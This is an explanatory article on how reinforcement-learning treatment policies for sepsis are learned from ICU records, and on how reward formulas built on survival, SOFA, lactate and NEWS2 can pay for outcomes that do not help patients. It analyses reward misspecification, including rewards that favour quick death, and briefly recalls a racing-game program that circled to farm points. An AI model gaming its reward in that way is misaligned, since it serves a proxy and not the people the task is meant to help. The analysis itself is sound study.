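# Reward signals in learned treatment policies for sepsis and intensive care, and how well they reflect patient outcomes

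## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a series of decisions. After each decision it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its choices to make the total reward as large as possible. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning are in games and simulated robotics, where an algorithm can make millions of attempts. Since about 2016, researchers have also applied it to the stored records of intensive care patients, most often patients with sepsis, hoping to find better rules for giving fluids, drugs and breathing support than the ones doctors follow now. A rule that maps a patient's current condition to a treatment is called a policy. The policy an algorithm learns depends on the reward researchers choose, which has usually been based on survival, a severity score,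 or some mixture of the two. It is an open question how far a policy that scores well on such a reward would also benefit patients.

### Sepsis, and the choice between fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis arises when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. The definition in general use comes from *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016). In practice, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the patient's SOFA score, a 24-point measure of organ failure, has risen by at least 2 points. Roughly one in ten such patients dies in hospital. In septic shock, the more dangerous form, the patient needs drugs to keep the mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) at 65 mm Hg, and has a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L even after receiving enough fluid. Lactate tends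 to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Worldwide, there are about 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths a year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline.

Doctors treat the infection in sepsis with antibiotics, and with surgery or drainage where needed. They also support the circulation, because sepsis makes blood vessels widen and leak, which lowers blood pressure and leaves organs with too little blood. The two main treatments for this are intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Fluid refills the vessels, but any excess collects in the lungs and other tissues. Vasopressors raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, but too high a dose can strain the heart and deprive the gut or fingers of blood. Norepinephrine is the usual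 first choice of vasopressor, and vasopressin is a common second.

Nobody knows the right balance of fluid and vasopressors with much confidence. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) rates the certainty of the evidence behind its recommendations, and the ratings for this decision are mostly poor. The guideline suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, about two litres for a 70 kg adult, based on low-certainty evidence. It suggests a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low after the first fluid, based on very low-certainty evidence. For patients who still show poor blood supply after 30 mL/kg, it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital. The pressure target of 65 mm Hg has moderate-certainty evidence, though the guideline suggests 60 to 65 for patients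 aged 65 and over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), an early and much-copied study, gave this uncertainty as a reason for applying an algorithm to these two treatments.

Doctors also make this choice repeatedly. A litre of fluid given at noon changes the blood pressure at two o'clock, which changes whether a vasopressor makes sense at three. The guideline recommends frequent reassessment and repeated lactate measurements to guide fluid treatment. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2022) points out that doctors reconsider vasopressors throughout the stay, according to how the patient responds, rather than deciding on admission to give them every day. Statisticians call a rule for adapting treatment in this way a dynamic treatment regime. Reinforcement learning suits the problem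 because it evaluates a decision by everything that follows it, including later decisions.

### From a hospital stay to rows of data

Treatment policies are nearly always learned from one of a few research databases of deidentified patient records. The most important is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which holds records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Early studies used its third version, MIMIC-III. The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers admissions from 2008 to 2022 in the release that *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* describes. The eICU database covers more hospitals. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used eICU records of 401,613 patients from 339 American hospitals. AmsterdamUMCdb is a Dutch database,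 and *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* provides open-source code that identifies its sepsis patients by the Sepsis-3 definition.

The field relies heavily on these few sources. Smit and colleagues reviewed 60 studies that tried to estimate the effects of intensive care treatments that change over time, 20 of them using reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the reinforcement-learning studies used open databases, compared with 15% of the others. The most common source was MIMIC-III, which comes from one teaching hospital in Boston, so much of the published research on learned policies reflects how that hospital treats patients.

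Most sepsis studies then divide the records in much the same way. Raghu and colleagues took 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, about 13% of whom died. They kept each patient's data from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis until 48 hours after it, and divided the data into four-hour windows, 18 for a full record. When a window held several readings of the same quantity, they took the mean or the sum. Each window became a list of 48 numbers, including age and sex, vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, about two dozen laboratory values, urine output, and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The list also includes SOFA and lactate, so researchers can compute a reward from them at every step.

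For each window, Raghu and colleagues recorded the total intravenous fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. They split the non-zero doses of each into quartiles and added a fifth level for no dose. The five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor form a grid of 25 possible combinations.

This design is still in use. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used four-hour windows, 48 variables and the same 5 by 5 grid on 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV, partly so that others could compare the results with earlier work. As is usual, they converted doses of five vasopressors into equivalent doses of norepinephrine, so the grid can represent how much vasopressor to give but not which one.

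Simplifying the records this way loses other information. A four-hour mean can hide a half-hour collapse in blood pressure. The order of events within a window is also lost, so a vasopressor that a nurse started because the pressure fell looks the same as one already running when it fell. The top dose quartile has no upper limit, so a large dose and a much larger one count as the same treatment. The record also stops 48 hours after onset, whatever happens to the patient afterwards.

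### Estimating what a treatment is worth

In reinforcement learning, the 48 numbers for one window are the state, and the grid cell that describes the treatment in that window is the action. The reward is a single number that researchers add to each step after the records have been collected. An intermediate reward comes at every step and is typically based on a change in a severity score or a laboratory value. A terminal reward comes once, at the end of the record, and usually depends on whether the patient lived.

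The return is the sum of the rewards over a stay, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for every window of delay. A reward that arrives 17 windows from now keeps 84% of its value if γ is 0.99, but only 17% if γ is 0.9. At 0.9, the algorithm gives far more weight to the next few hours than to the outcome of the stay.

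The usual method for finding a policy is Q-learning. It estimates, for every state s and action a, a quantity Q(s, a): the return to expect if the patient is in state s, gets treatment a now, and gets the best available treatment at every step after that. The estimates start out arbitrary. The algorithm then goes through the records one step at a time, looks at the state, the treatment, the reward r and the state s′ in the next window, and corrects its estimate:

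Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all 25 actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) give this rule and its theory in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. As a made-up example, suppose the current estimate for a treatment is 4, the reward in this window is 1, and the best treatment in the next state has an estimated value of 6. With γ at 0.9, this step alone suggests a value of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is 2.4 above the current estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1 × 2.4, to 4.24.

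The last window has no next state, so its correction uses only the final reward. On later passes, that value moves back one window at a time, until a death on the second day lowers the estimate for treatments on the first. This spreads credit and blame over a long chain of decisions without anyone having to specify which decision mattered. In each state, the learned policy chooses the action with the highest Q.

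Raghu and colleagues trained a neural network to output the Q values of all 25 actions for any state, because no two patients share the same 48 numbers and a table of Q values would be useless. Plain Q-learning tends to overestimate these values, because the maximum in the formula favours actions whose estimated values are too high, so they used a second network to reduce the overestimation. They also had the network estimate how good the patient's state is separately from how much a given treatment adds, so that treatments would not all look excellent just because a patient was close to discharge.

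This approach assumes that the current state and treatment contain all the relevant information about what happens next. Riachi and colleagues observe that researchers can always satisfy this assumption in principle by including enough of the patient's history in the state. The standard state design includes few trends, so a patient whose lactate has fallen from 8 to 4 looks much like one whose lactate has risen from 2 to 4.

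### Learning without trying anything

An algorithm learning to play a game explores by occasionally making an unusual move to see what happens. No hospital could allow that with doses of norepinephrine, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns only from decisions that doctors have already made. The way those doctors treated patients, as shown in the records, is called the clinicians' policy.

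Q-learning is guaranteed to find the right answer only if every action occurs repeatedly in every state, and hospital records come nowhere near this. In severe sepsis almost everyone gets aggressive treatment, and Riachi and colleagues stress that an algorithm cannot learn how harmful it is to withhold that treatment from records in which nobody withheld it. The network tends to overestimate the value of combinations of state and action that are missing from the data. Trying these treatments on real patients would soon correct the estimates, but training only on existing records leaves the errors in place. Later work often adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for rare treatments; Tan and colleagues used one such method, conservative Q-learning.

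The choice of reward also matters especially in offline learning. The algorithm is meant to improve on the doctors' decisions rather than imitate them, so only the reward defines good care. When an algorithm can act, researchers can usually spot a badly chosen reward by watching how the algorithm behaves. Riachi and colleagues recall a racing game in which a program that earned points for hitting targets went round in circles, hitting the same ones as they reappeared, and never finished the race. Researchers cannot watch an offline policy treat patients. They have its Q values and often an estimate, made from the records, of the return it would have earned (off-policy evaluation). Both are in the units of the chosen reward, so researchers cannot use either to tell whether that reward is wrong. Tan and colleagues likewise attribute the strong dependence of such policies on the reward to the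 lack of any safe way to explore. The choice of state, the algorithm and gaps in the data also shape the policy.

The other main difficulty with records is confounding by indication. Doctors treat sicker patients differently, for reasons that the record does not fully show, and this distorts comparisons between treatments. Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure, heart rate and lactate. One has mottled skin and an ashen face, so the doctor starts norepinephrine at once, but the patient dies. The other looks well enough to wait and survives without the drug. The Society of Critical Care Medicine guideline lists mottled skin and an ashen appearance among the signs of unstable shock, but neither is among the 48 variables. The algorithm therefore has data on two patients who seem identical, except that one got norepinephrine and died. Over thousands of stays, this pattern can make a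 helpful drug look harmful.

Statisticians can adjust for differences that the record contains. Adjusting is harder when treatment and condition keep affecting each other, as when doctors give a vasopressor for low blood pressure and the drug then changes the blood pressure, but methods exist for that too. No method can adjust for something that nobody recorded, so any causal reading of these records assumes that the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Smit and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and found that 35% never mentioned this assumption. They also found that 68% never mentioned the related requirement that every kind of patient should sometimes get the treatment and sometimes not.

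### SOFA, a description of organ failure

Many of the rewards use a severity score, and the two most important here are SOFA and NEWS2. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, dates from a 1994 consensus meeting at Versailles, and a European working group published it in 1996 (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*). It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total from 0 (no organ failure) to 24. The cut-offs below for the lungs, platelets, liver and brain come from MDCalc, a website of clinical calculators. The drug doses come from *The SOFA score*, and the kidney values come from the MSD Manuals' *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*.

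| Organ system | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air breathed (mm Hg) | 400 or more | 300–399 | 200–299 | 100–199, on a ventilator | under 100, on a ventilator |
| Clotting: platelets (thousands per µL) | 150 or more | 100–149 | 50–99 | 20–49 | under 20 |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12.0 or more |
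| Circulation: mean arterial pressure (mm Hg), or drug dose (µg per kg per minute) | pressure 70 or more | pressure under 70 | dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | dopamine above 5, or epinephrine or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | dopamine above 15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine above 0.1 |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL), or urine output | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or under 500 mL a day | above 5.0, or under 200 mL a day |

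In the circulation row, unlike most of the others, blood pressure decides only between 0 and 1 point. From 2 points upward, the grade depends on which drug the patient is getting and at what dose. A patient with a mean pressure of 62 and no drugs scores 1. If a doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min and the pressure rises to 72, the score rises to 3. Yu and colleagues note that this happens even at doses far below 0.1. The lung score also depends on treatment, but less so, since a patient who is not on a ventilator cannot score more than 2. The table does not include vasopressin.

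SOFA's developers wanted a common way to describe the degree of a patient's organ failure and track it from day to day. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) stress in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that the developers meant the score to describe, not predict, although higher scores are associated with higher mortality. Singer and colleagues, who based the definition of sepsis on SOFA, wrote that the score is "not intended to be used as a tool for patient management" and warned that treatment can affect the points for circulation.

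In October 2025 Ranzani and colleagues published a revision, SOFA-2, after several rounds of expert voting and an analysis of 3.34 million intensive care admissions in nine countries. The six organs and the 24-point range remain. The biggest changes concern the treatments that count:

- For circulation, norepinephrine and epinephrine together now score 2 points up to 0.2 µg/kg/min, 3 points up to 0.4, and 4 points above that. Any other vasopressor alone scores 2, and adding one to norepinephrine raises the grade by a point, up to the maximum of 4. Vasopressin therefore counts for the first time. Mechanical support of the heart scores 4.
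- For the lungs, the cut-offs move to 300, 225, 150 and 75, and support short of a full ventilator, such as high-flow oxygen through the nose, now qualifies a patient for the upper grades.
- For the kidneys, dialysis scores 4 points, as does meeting the criteria for it.
- For the brain, a patient who needs drugs for delirium scores at least 1. The upper cut-offs for platelets and some of those for bilirubin have also moved.

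The original circulation scale gave only 0.9% of patients 2 points, because modern units go straight to norepinephrine, which scores 3. SOFA-2 gives 8.9% of patients 2 points. Among 289,000 eICU patients, 49% kept the same total score under SOFA-2, 40% got a lower one and 11% a higher one. Prediction of death in intensive care barely changed. A randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor about 79% of the time with SOFA-2 and 77% with the original (counting ties as half). Policies from before the revision use the original scoring table, so a given SOFA score in those studies may not be equivalent to the same score in newer ones.

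### NEWS2, an alarm for hospital wards

The Royal College of Physicians in London published NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, in 2017. It has seven items and a maximum of 20 points. A nurse can work it out at the bedside in a minute or two, without a blood test.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, or 25 or more |
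| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Supplemental oxygen | no | – | yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, or 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, or 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or fewer, or 131 or more |
| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, or 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

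Supplemental oxygen adds 2 points regardless of its effect. A patient with a saturation of 97% on an oxygen mask scores 2 on the two oxygen items together, while a patient with the same saturation on room air scores 0. A second saturation scale is used for patients with certain chronic lung diseases, for whom too much oxygen is dangerous. It sets the target at 88–92% and adds points when oxygen treatment raises saturation above that range. Vasopressors, fluids and ventilators are not part of the score.

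The Royal College designed NEWS2 to identify patients on general wards and in ambulances who are getting worse. A total score of 5 or more should prompt an urgent review by a clinician, and 7 or more an emergency response. The 2026 sepsis guideline also recommends NEWS2 as one of the tools for screening acutely ill patients in hospital. In both uses, when a patient's score is high, a clinician assesses the patient and chooses the treatment. Neither the Royal College nor the developers of SOFA designed their score as a target for treatment to lower.

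## What each reward formula pays for

Researchers have nevertheless used both scores as targets, usually by adding them to a reward for survival. Every formula then determines how large a fall in lactate, for example, counts as much as a life saved. This ratio can be calculated from the formula alone, and the algorithm makes trade-offs according to it even if nobody calculated it beforehand.

### Survival alone

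The simplest reward gives nothing until the end of the record. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues used it in 2018 for the AI Clinician, a policy for fluids and vasopressors that many later studies build on:

r = 0 at every step before the last; at the last step, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died

They measured survival at 90 days and set the discount factor, γ, to 0.99. Riachi and colleagues point out that with a value this high, the reward penalizes a late death almost as much as an early one.

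The figure of 100 is arbitrary unless researchers add other rewards to the sum. If p is the chance of survival, the expected return before discounting is 100 × (2p − 1), so the policy with the highest return also has the highest survival. The same is true with 1 in place of 100, and *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) scores policies with +1 for a discharge and −1 for a death.

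Riachi and colleagues consider a reward of this kind simpler and less prone to misspecification than one built on SOFA. Its best-known weakness is that it carries little information. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used data from 15,415 patients, 1,880 of whom died, with about 186,000 steps between time windows. That is one outcome for every 12 decisions, and one death for every 99. If a patient dies on the third day, the reward does not indicate which earlier doses, if any, did harm. An algorithm can only work this out by averaging over many similar patients, which takes a lot of data and leaves noisy estimates. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add that the reward ignores how fast the disease is progressing and how abnormal the vital signs are.

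A reward for survival must also specify when survival is measured, and researchers disagree about this. Komorowski's group used 90 days. Raghu and colleagues rewarded survival of the intensive care stay, although elsewhere in the paper they name in-hospital death as the outcome of interest. Luo and colleagues reused most of Komorowski's data preparation but, on clinical advice, switched from 90-day to in-hospital death to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment. The choice changes which patients count as survivors. A patient who leaves intensive care alive on day 4 and dies on a ward on day 9 counts as a survivor under an intensive care reward but as a death under a hospital one. A patient who goes home well and dies of cancer on day 80 counts as a death at 90 days, though changing the norepinephrine dose on the first day probably could not have prevented it. A longer horizon is closer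 to what patients care about, but it also includes more deaths that the policy could not have prevented.

Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision by doctors and family to withdraw life support. In such a record, the vasopressor dose drops to zero and the patient then dies, which looks the same as a doctor stopping the drug too early. The algorithm lowers its estimate of the value of stopping vasopressors in both cases. It cannot tell them apart because the 48 variables that Raghu and colleagues used do not include whether a patient had agreed to limits on treatment. The reward also gives the full penalty for a death that the patient would have preferred to weeks on a ventilator. If the reward depends on leaving hospital alive, a dying patient who is transferred to a hospice counts as a survivor and earns +15, while the same patient would earn −15 in a hospital that provides hospice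 care itself.

Finally, a reward based only on survival does not measure the survivor's condition. A patient who leaves on permanent dialysis and can no longer live alone brings the same reward as one who is back at work in a month. Tan and colleagues mainly object to this, and they extend the objection to deaths, since a rapid collapse and a long illness that did not respond to any treatment also count the same. They also note that as fewer patients die of sepsis, treatments may differ in how much organ support patients need without any detectable difference in mortality.

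### Adding SOFA and lactate

Researchers mostly add severity scores to deal with the lack of information. In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023), low 90-day mortality remains the ultimate goal, but because that signal is sparse and delayed the algorithm also receives four more frequent rewards, among them the change in SOFA over one window and over two. The most widely copied formula of this type is the one Raghu and colleagues published in 2017. At each step before the last, with a prime marking the value in the next window, the reward is

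r = −0.025 · [1 if SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0, otherwise 0] − 0.125 · (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 · tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

and at the last step it is +15 for survival or −15 for death. The function tanh roughly equals its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large.

They argue that because the aim is survival, the algorithm should gain reward when the patient improves and lose it when the patient gets worse. They considered SOFA and lactate among the best indicators of a patient's health. They kept the weights small so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the 15 at the end. They used tanh because the largest lactate changes were far bigger than the average one, and it caps the reward for any single change at 2. They chose the weights after trying several sets.

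A one-point fall in SOFA adds 0.125 to the reward, so a fall from 24 to 0, from complete failure of all six organ systems to none, adds only 3. A fall in lactate of 1 mmol/L adds 2 × 0.76 = 1.52, about as much as a fall of 12 SOFA points, which would take three organ systems from their worst grade to normal. Most of the reward between admission and the final window therefore comes from lactate, although people often describe the formula as SOFA-based. The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score is 0.025 whether the score is 2 or 20, although Raghu and colleagues write that the formula penalises high scores.

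The cap on lactate has odder effects because it makes the total reward depend on how quickly lactate changes. Suppose lactate rises by 2 in one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next two. The rise contributes −2 × 0.964 = −1.93 and the two falls add 3.05, for a total of about +1.12, although lactate is back where it began. If lactate instead rises by 1 twice and then falls by 2 in one window, the total is −1.12. Slow recovery also receives a larger reward than fast recovery. A fall from 10 to 2 adds 12.2 if it is spread evenly over eight windows and 2.0 if it happens in one.

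The reward also depends on how often the hospital measures lactate, for the same reason. Tan and colleagues, like many others, fill gaps in the record by carrying the last value forward. Suppose a patient's lactate falls by 1 in each of four windows. If a nurse draws blood every time, the reward totals 6.1. If nobody measures lactate until the end, the record has three windows of no change and one fall of 4, and the total is 2.0 for the same illness and recovery.

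The intermediate rewards seem to add very little to the return over a typical stay, as intended. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and Singh, 2018) used the same reward and found an average return of 9.90 for doctors' treatment. With 15,583 survivors and 2,315 deaths, the final ±15 alone would average 11.1, or about 9.8 after a discount of 0.99 per window over a dozen windows.

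But each decision the algorithm makes is between two doses in one four-hour window, and these may differ in their effect on survival by a percentage point or less. The rewards for survival and death are 30 apart, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.3 to the expected reward. The 1.12 from the lactate round trip therefore counts as much as a gain of 3.7 percentage points in survival, and a fall of 1 mmol/L counts as much as a gain of 5. Few intensive care treatments have shown a benefit that large, so in a single decision the lactate term can easily outweigh the outcome it was supposed to support.

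### Why changes cancel out

There is a known way to add intermediate rewards without altering which policy is best. It is called potential-based shaping, and Riachi and colleagues take it from a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The designer picks any function Φ of the patient's state, such as an estimate of the risk of death with a minus sign in front, and adds this to the original reward at each step:

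F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

F is harmless because nearly all of its terms cancel when summed over a stay. The value of Φ in the second window is added in the first step and, once discounting is applied, subtracted in the second. The same happens for every window in between, so a record with T steps leaves only γᵀ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). No treatment can change the first state. If the designer also sets Φ to zero at the end of the record, the last state drops out too, and the best policy is the same one that was best for survival alone. The algorithm finds it faster because it receives feedback during the stay. Riachi and colleagues stress that without further knowledge of how patients respond to treatment, no other form of added reward carries this guarantee.

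They also observe that the formula of Raghu and colleagues does not have this form. The SOFA part comes very close, because it is a plain difference that lacks only the γ. At γ = 0.99, the omission lowers the total reward by about 0.2 over a full record for a patient who stays at a SOFA of 10. Because the formula does not reset the score at the end, the SOFA changes also add 0.125 × (first score − last score), which can never exceed 3. The SOFA changes therefore leave the survival goal almost intact. The guarantee fails for the lactate part because the formula caps each change separately, and the capped changes no longer cancel. Capping the lactate level first and then taking the difference would have avoided this.

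Peng and colleagues went further and built the whole reward from a difference. They first trained a small neural network to predict the probability of death, f, from a patient's current measurements. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death from one window to the next:

r = log[f / (1 − f)] − log[f′ / (1 − f′)]

Their printed equation has an extra f′ that the description does not explain. They chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly narrow range. The reward is 0.81 when predicted risk falls from 20% to 10% and 0.70 when it falls from 2% to 1%, although the first fall would save ten patients in a hundred and the second only one.

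These differences cancel as well, so apart from discounting, a patient's return is the predicted log-odds on arrival minus the predicted log-odds at the end. Shaping is supposed to leave an original reward unchanged, but here there is no original reward. Whether the patient lived affects the return only through the network, which classified 73.1% of test cases correctly. Peng and colleagues say they chose this reward because they could not evaluate the policies reliably when they used mortality itself as the objective. Riachi and colleagues point out that the network learned its risks from patients whom doctors were treating. If doctors nearly always correct a low blood pressure within the hour, low blood pressure will look fairly safe, and a policy that leaves it untreated will get credit for safety that came from the doctors' treatment.

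Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, also base the reward on a difference between scores. They wanted a policy for heparin, a drug against blood clots, in patients with sepsis after surgery, and they found SOFA too coarse to register the effect of a single treatment. For example, platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1 point while a count of 99 scores 2, although 102 is much closer to 99. They therefore replaced SOFA's steps with smooth curves to make a new score, cxSOFA. On the platelet curve, counts of 149, 102 and 99 score 0, 0.94 and 0.99. The reward at each step is the fall in cxSOFA, except that the last step before a death gives −15. Survival adds no reward. A one-point improvement is therefore worth a fifteenth of the difference in reward between survival and death, compared with a 240th under the formula of Raghu and colleagues.

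### Why levels add up

Some rewards include a penalty for how high a score is, alongside or instead of a term for how it changes. Nothing offsets this penalty, and its total grows with every time window in the record.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to guide treatment in the first 24 hours after onset, and so put more weight on how the patient's condition changes in that period. They used two-hour windows and the reward

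r = −0.1 · SOFA − (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 · tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

with +25 or −25 at the end for survival or death in intensive care. (As printed, the lactate term subtracts a value from itself, presumably by a slip.) The weight on a change in SOFA is eight times that of Raghu and colleagues while the lactate weight is the same, so a fall of 1 mmol/L is now worth 1.5 SOFA points and not 12. Wang and colleagues, too, settled on their weights by trying several.

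The −0.1 penalty per SOFA point applies every two hours, so a patient who stays at a SOFA of 10 loses 1 point each time and 12 over a day. Among patients who die, the return is therefore higher for a quick death than a slow one. At a constant SOFA of 15, a patient who dies after four hours ends with −28 and one who dies after 24 hours with −43. Discounting narrows that gap only a little. The final ±25 is large enough that survivors still score higher than patients who die, at least when this is the only penalty considered. But a treatment that keeps a dying patient alive for another day lowers the return, even though something else might have worked in that time.

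The table expresses these formulas in percentage points of survival, ignoring discounting, to show how much extra survival an algorithm would give up for each event.

| Reward | Survival minus death | SOFA falls by 1 | Lactate falls by 1 mmol/L | One day at a constant SOFA of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician (2018) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raghu and colleagues | 30 | +0.4 | +5.1 | −0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 | +2.0 | +3.0 | −24 |
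| Liu and colleagues | 15 | +6.7 | 0 | 0 |

The value of one SOFA point differs by a factor of 16 across rewards designed for the same goal. None of these papers bases its figure on what patients or doctors would accept.

When Tan and colleagues restate the SOFA-lactate reward as a baseline in 2026, a small change in wording turns the penalty for an unchanged SOFA score into one that depends on how many organ systems have any points, whether or not the score has changed. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) uses another variant, which combines the change in SOFA with tanh(SOFA − 6). The stated reason for the 6 is that mortality rises sharply above that score. The tanh term changes mostly near 6, going from −0.76 at a score of 5 to +0.76 at 7, and hardly changes between 9 and 24. A very sick patient who improves from 20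 to 10 therefore gains almost nothing from this term, while a patient who stays at 4 gets a small bonus for every time window in the record.

Levels matter most in the NEWS2 reward. Luo and colleagues scale the score to run from 0 to 1 and define

r = −NEWS2 at every step, with a further −1 at the last step if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived

They chose NEWS2 to keep up with current practice, citing clinical studies that suggest it may do better than SOFA in sepsis. They interpret the scaled score as a probability of death, so every part of the reward is in the same units. They argue that this removes the need to tune weights.

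Scaling the score does not remove the weights, because the score counts up to 18 times and death counts once. Suppose each score is simply divided by the maximum of 20, and a patient has a NEWS2 of 8. If the patient recovers slowly, with an average score of 6 over 18 windows, the return is −18 × 0.3 = −5.4. If the patient deteriorates to a steady 10 and dies after four windows, the return is −4 × 0.5 − 1 = −3, which is higher than the return for survival. Converting each score into a realistic probability of death would make the penalties for middling scores much smaller, and survival might then have the higher return. With either scaling, once a patient's scaled scores add up to more than 1, the total penalty for illness exceeds the penalty for death, and the algorithm gets a higher return from whatever ends the record soonest, whether early discharge or early death.

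### When the treatment is part of the score

In all these formulas, a higher score means a sicker patient, but some of the points come directly from what doctors do. When norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min raises mean arterial pressure from 62 to 72 mmHg, the circulation part of the original SOFA rises from 1 point to 3. If systolic pressure rises from 88 to 112 mmHg at the same time, the blood pressure item of NEWS2 falls from 3 points to 0. The same successful treatment therefore counts as a deterioration under the SOFA reward and a clear improvement under the NEWS2 reward.

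The formula of Raghu and colleagues subtracts 0.25 for the two extra SOFA points, which a fall in lactate of 0.13 mmol/L offsets. The formula of Wang and colleagues subtracts 2 at once and another 0.2 for every two hours that norepinephrine runs. The initial 2 is restored if the doctor stops the drug and the circulation score returns to 1 before the record ends, but in septic shock a one-day record may end too soon for that. Above 0.1 µg/kg/min the circulation score is already at its maximum of 4, so both formulas penalize starting norepinephrine but add no further penalty for doubling or tripling a high dose.

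The reward also depends on which drug is used. Wang and colleagues let their policy dose vasopressin separately from norepinephrine, but the original SOFA does not count vasopressin. If vasopressin brings the patient's pressure above 70, the circulation score falls from 1 to 0. If norepinephrine has the same effect, the score rises from 1 to 3. The reward therefore favours vasopressin by 3 points, equivalent to 6 percentage points of survival, only because of how a committee wrote the scoring table in the 1990s. However, the learned policy used larger doses of both groups of drugs than the doctors had, so this incentive alone does not determine what an algorithm will do. SOFA-2, which counts both drugs, would narrow the difference.

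Smoothing the score, as cxSOFA does, doesn't remove the jump when a doctor starts norepinephrine. A mean pressure of 62 without drugs scores 1.6. The norepinephrine curve is evidently meant to start at 3 and reach 4 at a dose of 0.1, although an error in the printed formula would hold it at 1. Starting the drug at 0.05 therefore raises the score from 1.6 to 3.5. The policy of Liu and colleagues controls only heparin, so when a doctor happens to start norepinephrine in the same window, the increase is wrongly attributed to heparin. Riachi and colleagues describe a similar fault in a policy for ordering blood tests whose reward included SOFA. Doctors test the sickest patients most, and those patients' scores stay high, so frequent testing looks harmful.

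NEWS2 has a similar problem because it adds 2 points when a patient is on oxygen. If oxygen raises a patient's saturation from 91% to 97%, the score improves by 1, from 3 to 2. If the saturation starts at 93%, the same treatment leaves the score unchanged, and if it starts at 94%, the score worsens by 1. Taking a patient off oxygen improves the score by 2 as long as the saturation stays at 96% or more. Sedation also distorts the scores for consciousness. A patient sedated for a ventilator scores 3 points for consciousness on NEWS2, and up to 4 on SOFA if the nurse charts the Glasgow Coma Scale as observed, even though the only change in the brain is the one the drug was meant to produce. The reward then rises when the sedation wears off, as it would if the patient had recovered.

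A designer can also put treatment into the reward on purpose. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built a set of simulated patients from MIMIC-III for comparing algorithms. Their reward accumulates continuously over time:

reward per unit of time = −(smoothed SOFA) − λ · (vasopressor dose)

where λ is a positive weight meant to discourage needlessly aggressive use. They prefer SOFA to a reward at the end because doctors can interpret it and because it gives feedback throughout, and they smooth it so that improvements between two thresholds count. They track lactate separately, as a safety limit. The formula has no term for death.

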